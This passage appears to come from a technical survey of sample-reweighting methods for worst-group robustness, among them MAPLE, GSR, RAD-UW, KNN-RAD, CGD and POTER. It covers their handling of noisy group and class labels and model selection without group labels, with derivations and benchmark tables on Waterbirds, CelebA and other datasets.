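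*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a related method, which learns a function that maps an example's loss to a weight. Fitting this function involves far fewer parameters than fitting a separate weight for every example. But if the function takes only the loss as input, it cannot distinguish a minority example from a mislabelled one.

### MAPLE

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied the one-step rule to Waterbirds and CelebA in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*. In each round, their method, MAPLE, trains a new network on the weighted data, applies the rule to the last training step, and updates the weights. It ran for 50 rounds of three epochs each on Waterbirds. MAPLE also learns to leave out some examples, which cut the inner training time from 8.4 to 6.7 GPU hours.

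Worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. The target loss in these experiments was CVaR, the average loss over the 20% of validation examples with the highest losses, so the weight updates did not need group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which give the algorithm some of the information that group labels would provide. CelebA's validation set does not give it this information, but the algorithm still raised blond men's share of the total weight from under 1% to about 20%.

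The learned weights also transferred between networks. Weights found with the smaller ResNet-18 produced 91.2% worst-group accuracy in that network and 91.6% in ResNet-50.

Zhou and colleagues argue that searching over weights causes less overfitting than training a large network directly on a robust objective. For a finite set $\mathcal{W}$ of possible weightings and $m$ target examples, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the expected target loss is within

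$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{W}|/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the best achievable, apart from any error in solving the outer problem. Here $M/m$ limits how much one target example can change the measured loss. The size of the network does not appear, but the number of weightings is enormous. Even if each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images could have only two possible weights, the bound with 1,199 target images would be about $2.4M$. For an average loss between 0 and 1, $M$ is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Thousands of adjustable weights can overfit a target set of this size.

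### Accounting for the rest of the training data

The one-step rule ignores how the other training examples respond when one weight changes. After a full round of training they may reverse much of that first step. An exact rule can account for this if the inner problem has a single, smooth minimum. Add an $L_2$ penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss. At the minimum, the total gradient is zero:

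$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) + \lambda\theta^* = 0.$$

This equation must remain true when $w_i$ changes. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised training loss. Solving for the change in parameters and applying the chain rule then gives

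$$\frac{\partial L_T(\theta^*)}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla L_T(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Statisticians call this an influence function. Unlike the one-step rule, it includes the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, which reduces movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply. The rest of the data constrains the parameters in those directions.

The two rules can rank the same examples differently. Suppose a classifier has one coefficient for the bird and one for the background, both positive for landbirds. The training loss has curvature 1 along the bird coefficient and 10 along the background coefficient, with no interaction. The target gradient is $(-1, 1)$, so the target loss falls if the bird coefficient rises or the background coefficient falls. Each score below is the rate at which the target loss falls as an example's weight grows, leaving out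 the step size.

| Example | Gradient (bird, background) | One-step score | Score with inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: landbird on water, bird partly hidden | (−1, 3) | 4 | 1.3 |
| B: landbird on water, bird clearly visible | (−2, 1) | 3 | 2.1 |
| C: landbird on land, labelled as a waterbird | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.8 |

The one-step rule ranks A highest because a single step on A lowers the background coefficient the most. But after retraining, a unit of extra weight on A would lower that coefficient by only 0.3, while a unit on B would raise the bird coefficient by 2. The exact rule therefore ranks B highest. It also reduces the weight of C, which the one-step rule would increase.

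### Group-robust sample reweighting

Qiao and colleagues built their 2025 method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), on the exact rule. The first stage trains a network by ERM on 90% of the training set, without group labels, and holds out the other 10%. The second stage freezes everything except the last layer, splits the labelled set into equal target and validation halves, and gives the held-out examples equal weights. It then repeats these steps 50 or 100 times:

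1. Fit the last layer to the weighted held-out examples, with an $L_2$ penalty.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the target half, and increase the importance of groups with high loss by the same kind of update as group DRO.
3. Use the influence function to calculate how each held-out example affects each group's target loss, and combine the results according to the groups' importance.
4. Adjust the example weights to lower the combined loss, set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one.
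5. Check worst-group performance on the validation half, and keep the last layer if it is the best so far.

Restricting the method to the last layer makes the exact rule usable. With cross-entropy loss and an $L_2$ penalty, a linear classifier has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. This Hessian is also small enough to compute, whereas that of a whole ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, would take up about two petabytes. Methods that avoid storing the matrix still needed between 3.6 and 18 hours for one update on Waterbirds, while the entire second stage of GSR took under five minutes.

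The penalty also keeps the weights from losing their effect on Waterbirds, where the 479 held-out images are fewer than the last layer's features.

The target and validation halves must be separate because the weights can overfit the target. By the zero-gradient equation above, the last layer's coefficients are a combination of the held-out examples' features, and the weights help set how much each example contributes. Choosing thousands of weights therefore comes close to choosing the classifier. On CelebA, GSR adjusts 16,277 weights using a target half with only about 91 blond men. Qiao and colleagues found that overfitting occurred easily there if the same examples were also used to select the model.

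### Results and the value of the Hessian

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO uses group labels for the full training set, while the other methods use them only for the validation set.

| Method | Use of the labelled set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| SSA | Predicting groups | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 | 81.3 |
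| DFR | Training the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| MAPLE | Target, whole network | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| GSR without the Hessian | Target, last layer | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| GSR | Target, last layer | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

GSR's one-point lead over DFR comes mostly from MultiNLI. The two methods tie on Waterbirds, and DFR is ahead on CelebA. On another dataset, of mostly indoor cats and mostly outdoor dogs, GSR reached 78.2% and DFR 71.4%, though GSR's results varied by about four points between runs.

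These gains came with lower average accuracy: GSR scored 3.2 points below ERM on Waterbirds and 6.2 points below it on CivilComments. Without the Hessian, GSR had 97.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 94.9% for the full method. Part of the difference in worst-group accuracy between the two versions may therefore come from how far each moved from ERM.

Qiao and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of the Hessian from that of retraining only the last layer. They used their simplified Colored MNIST and a network with about 5,000 parameters, small enough to retrain in full.

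| Part retrained | Hessian | Worst-group accuracy | Time relative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 81.2 | 1 |
| Last layer | Omitted | 91.1 | 1.2 |
| Last layer | Included | 91.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole network | Omitted | 91.9 | 11 |
| Whole network | Roughly approximated | 80.2 | 11 |
| Whole network | Included | 94.1 | 100 |

Including the Hessian made almost no difference when only the last layer was trained, but it helped when the whole network could change. A rough approximation of the Hessian performed worse than leaving it out, and also worse than ERM. Large networks would need such approximations, so extending the exact rule beyond the last layer remains difficult.

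Like DFR, GSR depends on the features the network learns in ordinary training. To test this, Qiao and colleagues removed the minority groups from the network's training data. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped to 32.6%, but GSR still reached 87.8% and DFR 89.1%. On MultiNLI, ERM reached 9.0%, GSR 74.2% and DFR 66.9%. Many of the useful features probably came from pretraining on other data.

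### What the learned weights look like

The best weights did not give the groups equal total weight on any of the four datasets. GSR raised the total weight of minority groups and generally lowered that of majority groups with a spurious correlation. MAPLE's weights on CelebA settled at about 20% of the total for each group of men and 30% for each group of women.

Weights also varied widely within groups. Most majority examples ended with weights near zero, while minority examples ranged from low to very high. When the minority is small, this flexibility may give a few photographs a large influence on the last layer. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set, for example, would contain about six waterbirds on land. Nam and colleagues' SSA avoids this problem by using the whole training set in its final stage.

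Individual weights are most useful when some of the class labels are wrong. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out set and left the target and validation halves unchanged. GSR's worst-group accuracy declined only slightly. With 40% of labels flipped on Waterbirds, about 140 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds, and only three or four waterbirds on land would still be labelled correctly. A method that balanced the recorded groups would therefore give most of the weight for waterbirds on land to mislabelled landbirds. GSR gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights near zero, because fitting them raised the target loss.

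The test covers only the second stage, because the network had learned its features from data without the added errors. The test also relies on a clean target set. Qiao and colleagues recommend spending more effort on the quality of that set when the budget is small. The set may not need to be large. Jo and colleagues report that POTER, another reweighting method, reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 group-labelled reference examples.

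## When group labels or class labels are wrong

Qiao and colleagues' method could ignore wrong class labels because its target set was clean. Many developers have no clean target set, and their group labels can be as unreliable as their class labels. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that survey respondents may conceal their religion or sexual orientation, and that developers may guess groups from postcodes or with a separate classifier. Human annotators also make mistakes. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) cite a study that found error rates of up to 40% in class labels for images, and they expect attribute labels to be about as inaccurate.

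### How wrong attributes undo the balancing

Stromberg and colleagues analyse a case with two equally common classes, two values of the attribute and correct class labels. Each of the two minority groups has a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each majority group has a share $1/2 - \pi_0$. Annotators record the wrong attribute with probability $p$, regardless of the example. The minority group's apparent share is then

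$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right).$$

The first term counts minority examples with the right attribute, and the second counts majority examples that the errors have moved into the minority group. If a developer gives each recorded group a quarter of the weight, the minority group's true share of the weight is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}.$$

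The table shows the effect when each minority group makes up 2% of the data.

| Attributes flipped | Recorded share of each minority group | Recorded members that belong there | True share after balancing | Worst-group accuracy in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 0.25 | 93% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 80% | 0.20 | 92% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 44% | 0.11 | 87% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 27% | 0.07 | 82% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 14% | 0.04 | 74% |
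| 50% | 25.0% | 4% | 0.02 | 65% |

With 5% of attributes flipped, correctly recorded minority examples make up 1.9% of the data, and majority examples recorded as minority make up 2.4%. Most of the recorded minority group therefore belongs to the majority, and the true minority examples in it get 0.11 of the total weight instead of the intended 0.25. With 10% flipped, they get 0.07. As with pseudo-groups, nearly all the harm comes from majority examples that enter the minority group, not from minority examples that drop out of it.

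The last column is based on a theorem by Stromberg and colleagues, who prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ rises and reaches the ERM level at $p = 1/2$, where the recorded attribute is random. This holds for both upweighting and downsampling. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a linear classifier with squared loss. All groups must have the same covariance and be symmetric around their means, and the difference between the classes must be the same for both values of the attribute. After rescaling to remove correlations between features, the direction that separates the classes must also be perpendicular to the one that separates the attribute values. The figures in the table come from applying their formula to normally distributed groups, with the classes and the attribute values each separated by three standard deviations. In this example, balancing with correct labels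 gains 28 points over ERM, and flipping a tenth of the attributes removes 11 of them.

### Ignoring the recorded groups

Since ERM doesn't use attributes, attribute errors cannot affect it. Stromberg and colleagues wanted a method with the same immunity but better worst-group accuracy. Their proposal, RAD-UW, combines regularised annotation of domains (RAD), where "domain" means the attribute, with upweighting. It works on the features of a trained network:

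1. Fit a linear classifier to the class labels with a strong $L_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero.
2. Mark every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example.
3. Fit a new last layer to all the examples, with the marked ones upweighted by a constant factor and another $L_1$ penalty.

The classifier in step 1 is an identification model that uses the penalty in place of early stopping. The penalty limits it to a few features, and on imbalanced data the spurious ones should be among the most useful. Switching to an $L_2$ penalty in step 1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but barely changed it on Waterbirds.

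To test the method, the researchers retrained the last layer on half of each dataset's validation set, after flipping some of the attributes. They kept the other half clean for tuning. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group upweighting, which has four columns, uses the recorded attributes in training.

| Dataset | Group upweighting, 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | Class upweighting | RAD-UW | No weights |
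|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 91.8 |
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 44.3 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 87.4 |
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 65.4 |
| CivilComments | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 58.6 |

The Waterbirds result hardly changes because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. If annotators flip a tenth of the backgrounds, about 47 landbirds move from land to water in the records and about 47 move the other way. The recorded groups keep their sizes, so the weights stay the same and the true groups keep their influence. In the formula, $\pi_0 = 1/4$ gives an apparent share of 1/4 for every $p$. The result is therefore not evidence that weighting tolerates wrong groups in skewed data. CivilComments is also fairly balanced by attribute,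 and class upweighting does as well as RAD-UW there.

CelebA and MultiNLI are more informative. The half of CelebA's validation set used for retraining has about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. With 10% of the attributes flipped, the group recorded as blond men would contain about 82 men and 144 women. At the same noise rate, the group recorded as entailments with a negation word in MultiNLI would contain about 276 true members and 1,347 others. The benefit of weighting on MultiNLI had almost disappeared at 10% noise, far below the 50% at which the theorem predicts a complete loss.

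Downsampling declined about as much as upweighting but varied more between runs. Averaging ten downsampled models raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.1% to 87.3% with correct attributes, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% of them flipped. Averaging reduces the effect of which examples happen to remain, but every model still learns from the same wrong records.

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that robustness to attribute noise requires ignoring the attribute labels altogether, but their results support only a weaker conclusion. When the labels are correct, ignoring them lowers the score by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI. Even with 5% of the labels flipped, group upweighting slightly outperforms RAD-UW on MultiNLI and Colored MNIST.

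The comparison also favours RAD-UW because the researchers tuned its weighting factor on clean group labels but set the weights for recorded groups by the usual ratio. In the example with 5% noise, weighting the recorded minority groups above that ratio would raise each group's true share from 0.11 towards 0.22. A developer whose clean set is as large as the retraining set could also fit the last layer to it directly, as deep feature reweighting does, but would then have less clean data for tuning.

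### Keeping noisy groups and limiting the error

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach and use the recorded groups while allowing for their errors. They train classifiers under fairness constraints, such as a requirement that every group have the same rate of positive predictions. Suppose a model satisfies the constraint on a recorded group whose distribution is within total-variation distance $\gamma$ of the true group's. They prove that it then violates the constraint on the true group by at most $\gamma$. The same argument applies to accuracy:

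$$A_{\text{true}} \ge A_{\text{recorded}} - \gamma.$$

Finding $\gamma$ is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues show that $\gamma$ can be set to the fraction of a group's members who are recorded in the wrong group, if the true and recorded groups are the same size. Rare groups often fail this condition. In the 5% example, the minority group's true share is 2% and its recorded share is 4.3%. Only 5% of its members are recorded wrongly, but 56% of the recorded group does not belong there, so the distance can be as high as 0.56. For a model that is 90% accurate on the recorded group, the bound would guarantee only 34% accuracy on the true one.

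Their first method, a form of DRO, requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within distance $\gamma$ of the recorded group. This protects the true group, but it can be very conservative. Their second method uses soft group assignments, which give each example a probability of belonging to each true group. The developer needs an auxiliary dataset that records both the true group $G$ and the noisy group $\hat G$, but it doesn't have to contain inputs or class labels. Let $w(j \mid \hat y, y, k)$ be the probability that an example belongs to true group $j$, given the model's prediction $\hat y$, the class $y$ and the recorded group $k$. These probabilities are unknown, but their average must match the auxiliary data:

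$$\sum_{\hat y,\, y} w(j \mid \hat y, y, k)\; P(\hat y, y \mid \hat G = k) = P(G = j \mid \hat G = k).$$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one over the true groups. Training then enforces the constraint for the least favourable probabilities that satisfy these conditions.

This gives a much better guarantee in the example. A model with 90% accuracy on the recorded minority group makes mistakes there on 0.43% of all examples. In the worst case, all of those mistakes fall on true minority members, and the model also misclassifies every true member recorded in the majority group, another 0.1% of all examples. The true minority group is 2% of all examples, and the model misclassifies at most 0.53%, so its accuracy on that group is at least 73%.

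In two case studies, both of Wang and colleagues' methods satisfied the fairness criteria on the true groups on average, while training on the recorded groups as if they were correct did not. They did not measure worst-group accuracy on benchmarks such as CelebA, so the results do not show which approach would score higher there. Whether to use the recorded labels depends mainly on what the developer knows about their errors. Without an estimate of how often each group is misrecorded, balancing by a rare group's recorded labels is risky, and ignoring them is reasonable. A modest audit that collects both the true and the recorded group for each example can make the noisy labels useful again.

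### Class errors that look like minority examples

A wrong class label puts an example in the wrong group and also trains the model on the wrong answer. Methods that search for a model's mistakes are especially vulnerable, because a biased model appears to get mislabelled majority examples wrong, just as it does minority examples. Suppose annotators gave the wrong class to a random 10% of the Waterbirds training set, and an identification model used only the background. The table shows which examples it would appear to get wrong.

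| Examples in the error set | Number |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on water, correct class | 166 |
| Waterbirds on land, correct class | 50 |
| Landbirds on land, labelled as waterbirds | 350 |
| Waterbirds on water, labelled as landbirds | 106 |

Correctly labelled minority examples make up only 32% of this error set, so no weighting factor could give them more than 32% of the total weight. A better loss function for the first model would not solve the problem. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that the predictions of a model that resists label noise still differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples still enter the error set. The version of SELF that selects by misclassification worsens the problem by keeping the examples with the highest loss.

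One response to wrong labels is to trim the examples with the highest losses, as DORO does, but this can also discard minority examples. Another is to restrict the adversary in DRO. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* added random class errors to Waterbirds and CelebA and found that JTT mainly upweighted mislabelled examples. The restricted adversary upweighted minority examples instead, since no simple rule based on the features can pick out random errors, and this led to much better worst-group accuracy. The restriction would not protect against errors that follow a visible pattern.

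Wrong class labels can undermine group DRO even when the attribute labels are correct, because a group with many class errors has a high loss that training cannot remove. If 20% of a group's class labels are randomly wrong in a two-class task, the lowest average cross-entropy a model can reach on that group without memorising the errors is 0.50, while the loss on a clean group can approach zero.

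Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested this with a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. All three had the same true boundary, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group, in effect discarding the 550 examples in the two clean groups, including the entire minority group.

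Their alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), favours groups whose training also helps the others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of group $i$'s loss. In its basic form, the method updates the group's weight $\alpha_i$ by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \exp\!\big(\eta_\alpha\, g_i \cdot \sum_j g_j\big)}{\sum_s \alpha_s \exp\!\big(\eta_\alpha\, g_s \cdot \sum_j g_j\big)}.$$

CGD gives a group more weight if a step along that group's gradient would lower the total loss across groups. In the same test, CGD reduced the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25, and the learned parameters varied much less between runs. A ResNet-18 experiment on handwritten digits showed the same pattern. However, the convergence proof for CGD concerns the average loss over groups, so the method does not guarantee the lowest possible worst-group loss.

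### Correcting classes by their neighbours

Another option is to repair the class labels before looking for minority examples. KNN-RAD, from Stromberg and colleagues, finds each example's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space and replaces its recorded class with the majority class among them. RAD then uses the corrected labels to identify the minority examples, and the last layer trains as before. KNN-SELF makes the same correction before running SELF.

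The vote works if neighbours usually share a true class and their label errors are independent. With 20% of labels wrong and 15 neighbours from the same class, the majority is wrong 0.4% of the time. With 30% wrong, it is wrong 5% of the time, so more noise requires more neighbours. In the reported results, the best number of neighbours, $k$, did increase with the noise rate.

They flipped class labels in the half of the validation set used for retraining and kept the other half clean for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent at different noise rates.

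| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 0.7 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 19.5 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| KNN-SELF | 92.7 | 89.6 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| KNN-RAD | 90.9 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 |
| Group upweighting, correct attributes | 91.6 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 |

The uncorrected methods fail badly, but a single round of voting restores most of their accuracy. Group upweighting also performs well, even though wrong class labels put many examples in the wrong group. Its weights depend on the size of each recorded group, not on which examples the model gets wrong.

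These results rely on a network that learned its features from clean data. Stromberg and colleagues state this assumption and cite work suggesting that features are fairly robust to label noise. In 2026, Jo and colleagues ran KNN-RAD with the errors in the original training set as well. At 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy was 68.9% on Waterbirds and 70.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.9% and 79.5% in the original experiments. Much of the method's apparent robustness therefore seems to come from learning the features on clean data.

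Neighbours are also less useful for correcting attribute labels, because training on the class makes examples of each class cluster tightly in the feature space, but nothing encourages examples with the same background or gender to do so. Stromberg and colleagues therefore advise against using the method to repair group labels.

### Weights from optimal transport

POTER, which Jo and colleagues proposed in 2026, sets weights by comparing the training data with a reference set drawn from validation examples with correct class and group labels. It gives more weight to training examples needed to match the reference set, and it does not use a model's losses or mistakes.

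The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ from a pretrained network, and let $c_{ij} = \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x'_j)\|^2$ be the cost of moving a unit of mass from training example $i$ to reference example $j$. Within each recorded class, with $n$ training and $m$ reference examples, the problem is

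$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{m},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount of mass moved from $i$ to $j$. The solution also gives each training example a dual potential $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more mass. The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

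where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. POTER then gives both classes the same total weight, caps extreme weights and trains a network once by weighted ERM.

Suppose that half of the reference waterbirds are on land, but only 5% of the training waterbirds are. Let all waterbirds with the same background have identical features, and let $D$ be the squared distance between the two backgrounds. Matching the reference set requires moving 45% of the training mass from water to land, at a transport cost of $D$ per unit. Extra mass on a waterbird on water adds to this excess, so its potential is $D$ higher than that of a waterbird on land, and the waterbird on land gets $e^{D/\tau}$ times as much weight. At $D/\tau = 2.94$, the two backgrounds have equal total weight. If the features distinguish the birds well, a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird is far from every reference waterbird,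 so its transport cost is high and its weight tends to be low.

A rule based only on distance to the nearest reference examples would miss part of this. In the example, every correctly labelled waterbird has a reference image at distance zero, so the rule would weight both backgrounds equally. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with nearest-neighbour distances on the original Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 76.7%.

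They then flipped class labels at random throughout the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The JTT and END figures come from an earlier paper, while the other methods ran under the same conditions as POTER. END selects examples by the uncertainty of a model's predictions rather than by its mistakes.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
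| Group DRO, with training group labels | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

At 30% noise on Waterbirds, POTER reaches 85.3%, compared with 68.9% for KNN-RAD and 52.2% for group DRO. On CelebA, POTER performs about as well as END at that noise rate, but far better when the labels are clean. It has no clear advantage on CivilComments, where POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR all score about 63% at 30% noise, probably because most of the gain comes from balancing the classes.

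Random errors spread over the whole dataset are the easier case for neighbour voting. Jo and colleagues also confined the errors to minority groups.

| Share of minority labels flipped | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 84.8 |

At a 60% error rate, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled as landbirds. A neighbour vote among them would usually pick the wrong class and could change the remaining correct labels too. POTER can still recognise the 22 correctly labelled images because they resemble its clean reference images. This kind of error affects only 3% of the Waterbirds training set and about 0.5% of CelebA's, so a developer who checked a random sample of labels might reasonably conclude that the data were nearly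 clean.

In these tests, Jo and colleagues built the reference set from minority examples alone when errors were confined to minority groups, but from equal numbers of majority and minority examples within each class when errors occurred across the whole dataset. A developer would not usually know which kind of noise was present. They also did not compare POTER with two natural alternatives that use a clean validation set: group-robust sample reweighting, and deep feature reweighting with the last layer fitted to that set. It is therefore unclear how much of POTER's advantage comes from optimal transport and how much from access to clean examples.

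POTER tolerates some errors in the reference set. On Waterbirds, flipping 30% of the reference set's class labels meant that about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds were landbirds, yet worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 82.5%. Using the whole validation set without group labels, and choosing settings by average accuracy, gave 89.3%. However, that validation set's balanced backgrounds also helped. With a validation set as skewed as the training data, the same procedure would do little to favour the minority.

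The method has no guarantee for the final classifier's accuracy. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on a representative validation set with class labels. If a group is missing from that set, the method may reduce the weight of its training examples because they look misplaced, as mislabelled examples do. The researchers leave this case as an open problem.

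## Tuning and judging a method without group labels

A method that trains without group labels can still need them for tuning. Its users must choose when to stop training the first model, how much to upweight that model's mistakes, how strongly to regularise the final model and which version of the final model to keep. Most papers in this field make these choices by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. In 2026, Jo and colleagues still treated having a small validation set of this kind as the realistic setting.

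Liu and colleagues measured how much JTT and two similar methods depend on those labels. They tuned each method twice on the validation set, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
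|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three methods then fall below ERM, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% when Liu and colleagues tuned it with group labels.

Average accuracy is a poor guide because a model can score well through the behaviour these methods are supposed to remove. On data with the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate, so it scores higher than a model that is 90% accurate in every group. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy led to weaker $L_2$ penalties and longer training, the conditions under which importance weights lose their effect in a large network. UMIX was much less sensitive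 to the choice of metric when Han and colleagues used average accuracy only to select the epoch.

### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is accuracy on the model's worst class, which needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues tested it in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models.

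In one experiment, they used different validation measures to decide when to stop training, and compared each with an oracle that stops when worst-group test accuracy is highest. The next table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each measure loses relative to the oracle.

| Measure used for stopping | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | Mean of 12 datasets |
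|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 17.9 |

Worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, was the best of 14 measures on ten of the datasets. When Yang and colleagues also used it to choose all the settings, the methods lost less than two points on average compared with selection by validation group labels.

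The rule misleads when the minority is a small part of its own class. In CelebA's training set, 5.7% of blond people are men. Suppose model A is 90% accurate on blond women and 45% on blond men, while model B is 86% accurate on both. On data with that mixture, their accuracies on the blond class are

$$0.943 \times 90 + 0.057 \times 45 = 87.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 86.0,$$

so the rule prefers A, whose worst-group accuracy is 41 points lower. CXRMultisite, where the rule did worst, has a similar structure. It combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, and a model can do well on both classes by recognising the hospital.

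The small loss on Waterbirds offers limited reassurance because backgrounds are balanced in its validation set, which makes accuracy on waterbirds the plain average of the accuracies on the two backgrounds. In a validation set as skewed as the training data, waterbirds on land would make up only 5% of the class and so would have little effect on its accuracy.

Worst-class accuracy also does not measure how many alarms are false. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, one model might find 70 of them and raise 30 false alarms, while another finds 90 and raises 90 false alarms. Worst-class accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from 70% to 50%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where trained models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class. This matters a good deal in medical diagnosis.

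### What the benchmark found about the methods

With no group labels in training or validation, methods for spurious correlations and class imbalance beat ERM fairly consistently. They improved little on ERM where the main problem was attribute imbalance, and not at all where the test data contained attributes absent from the training data.

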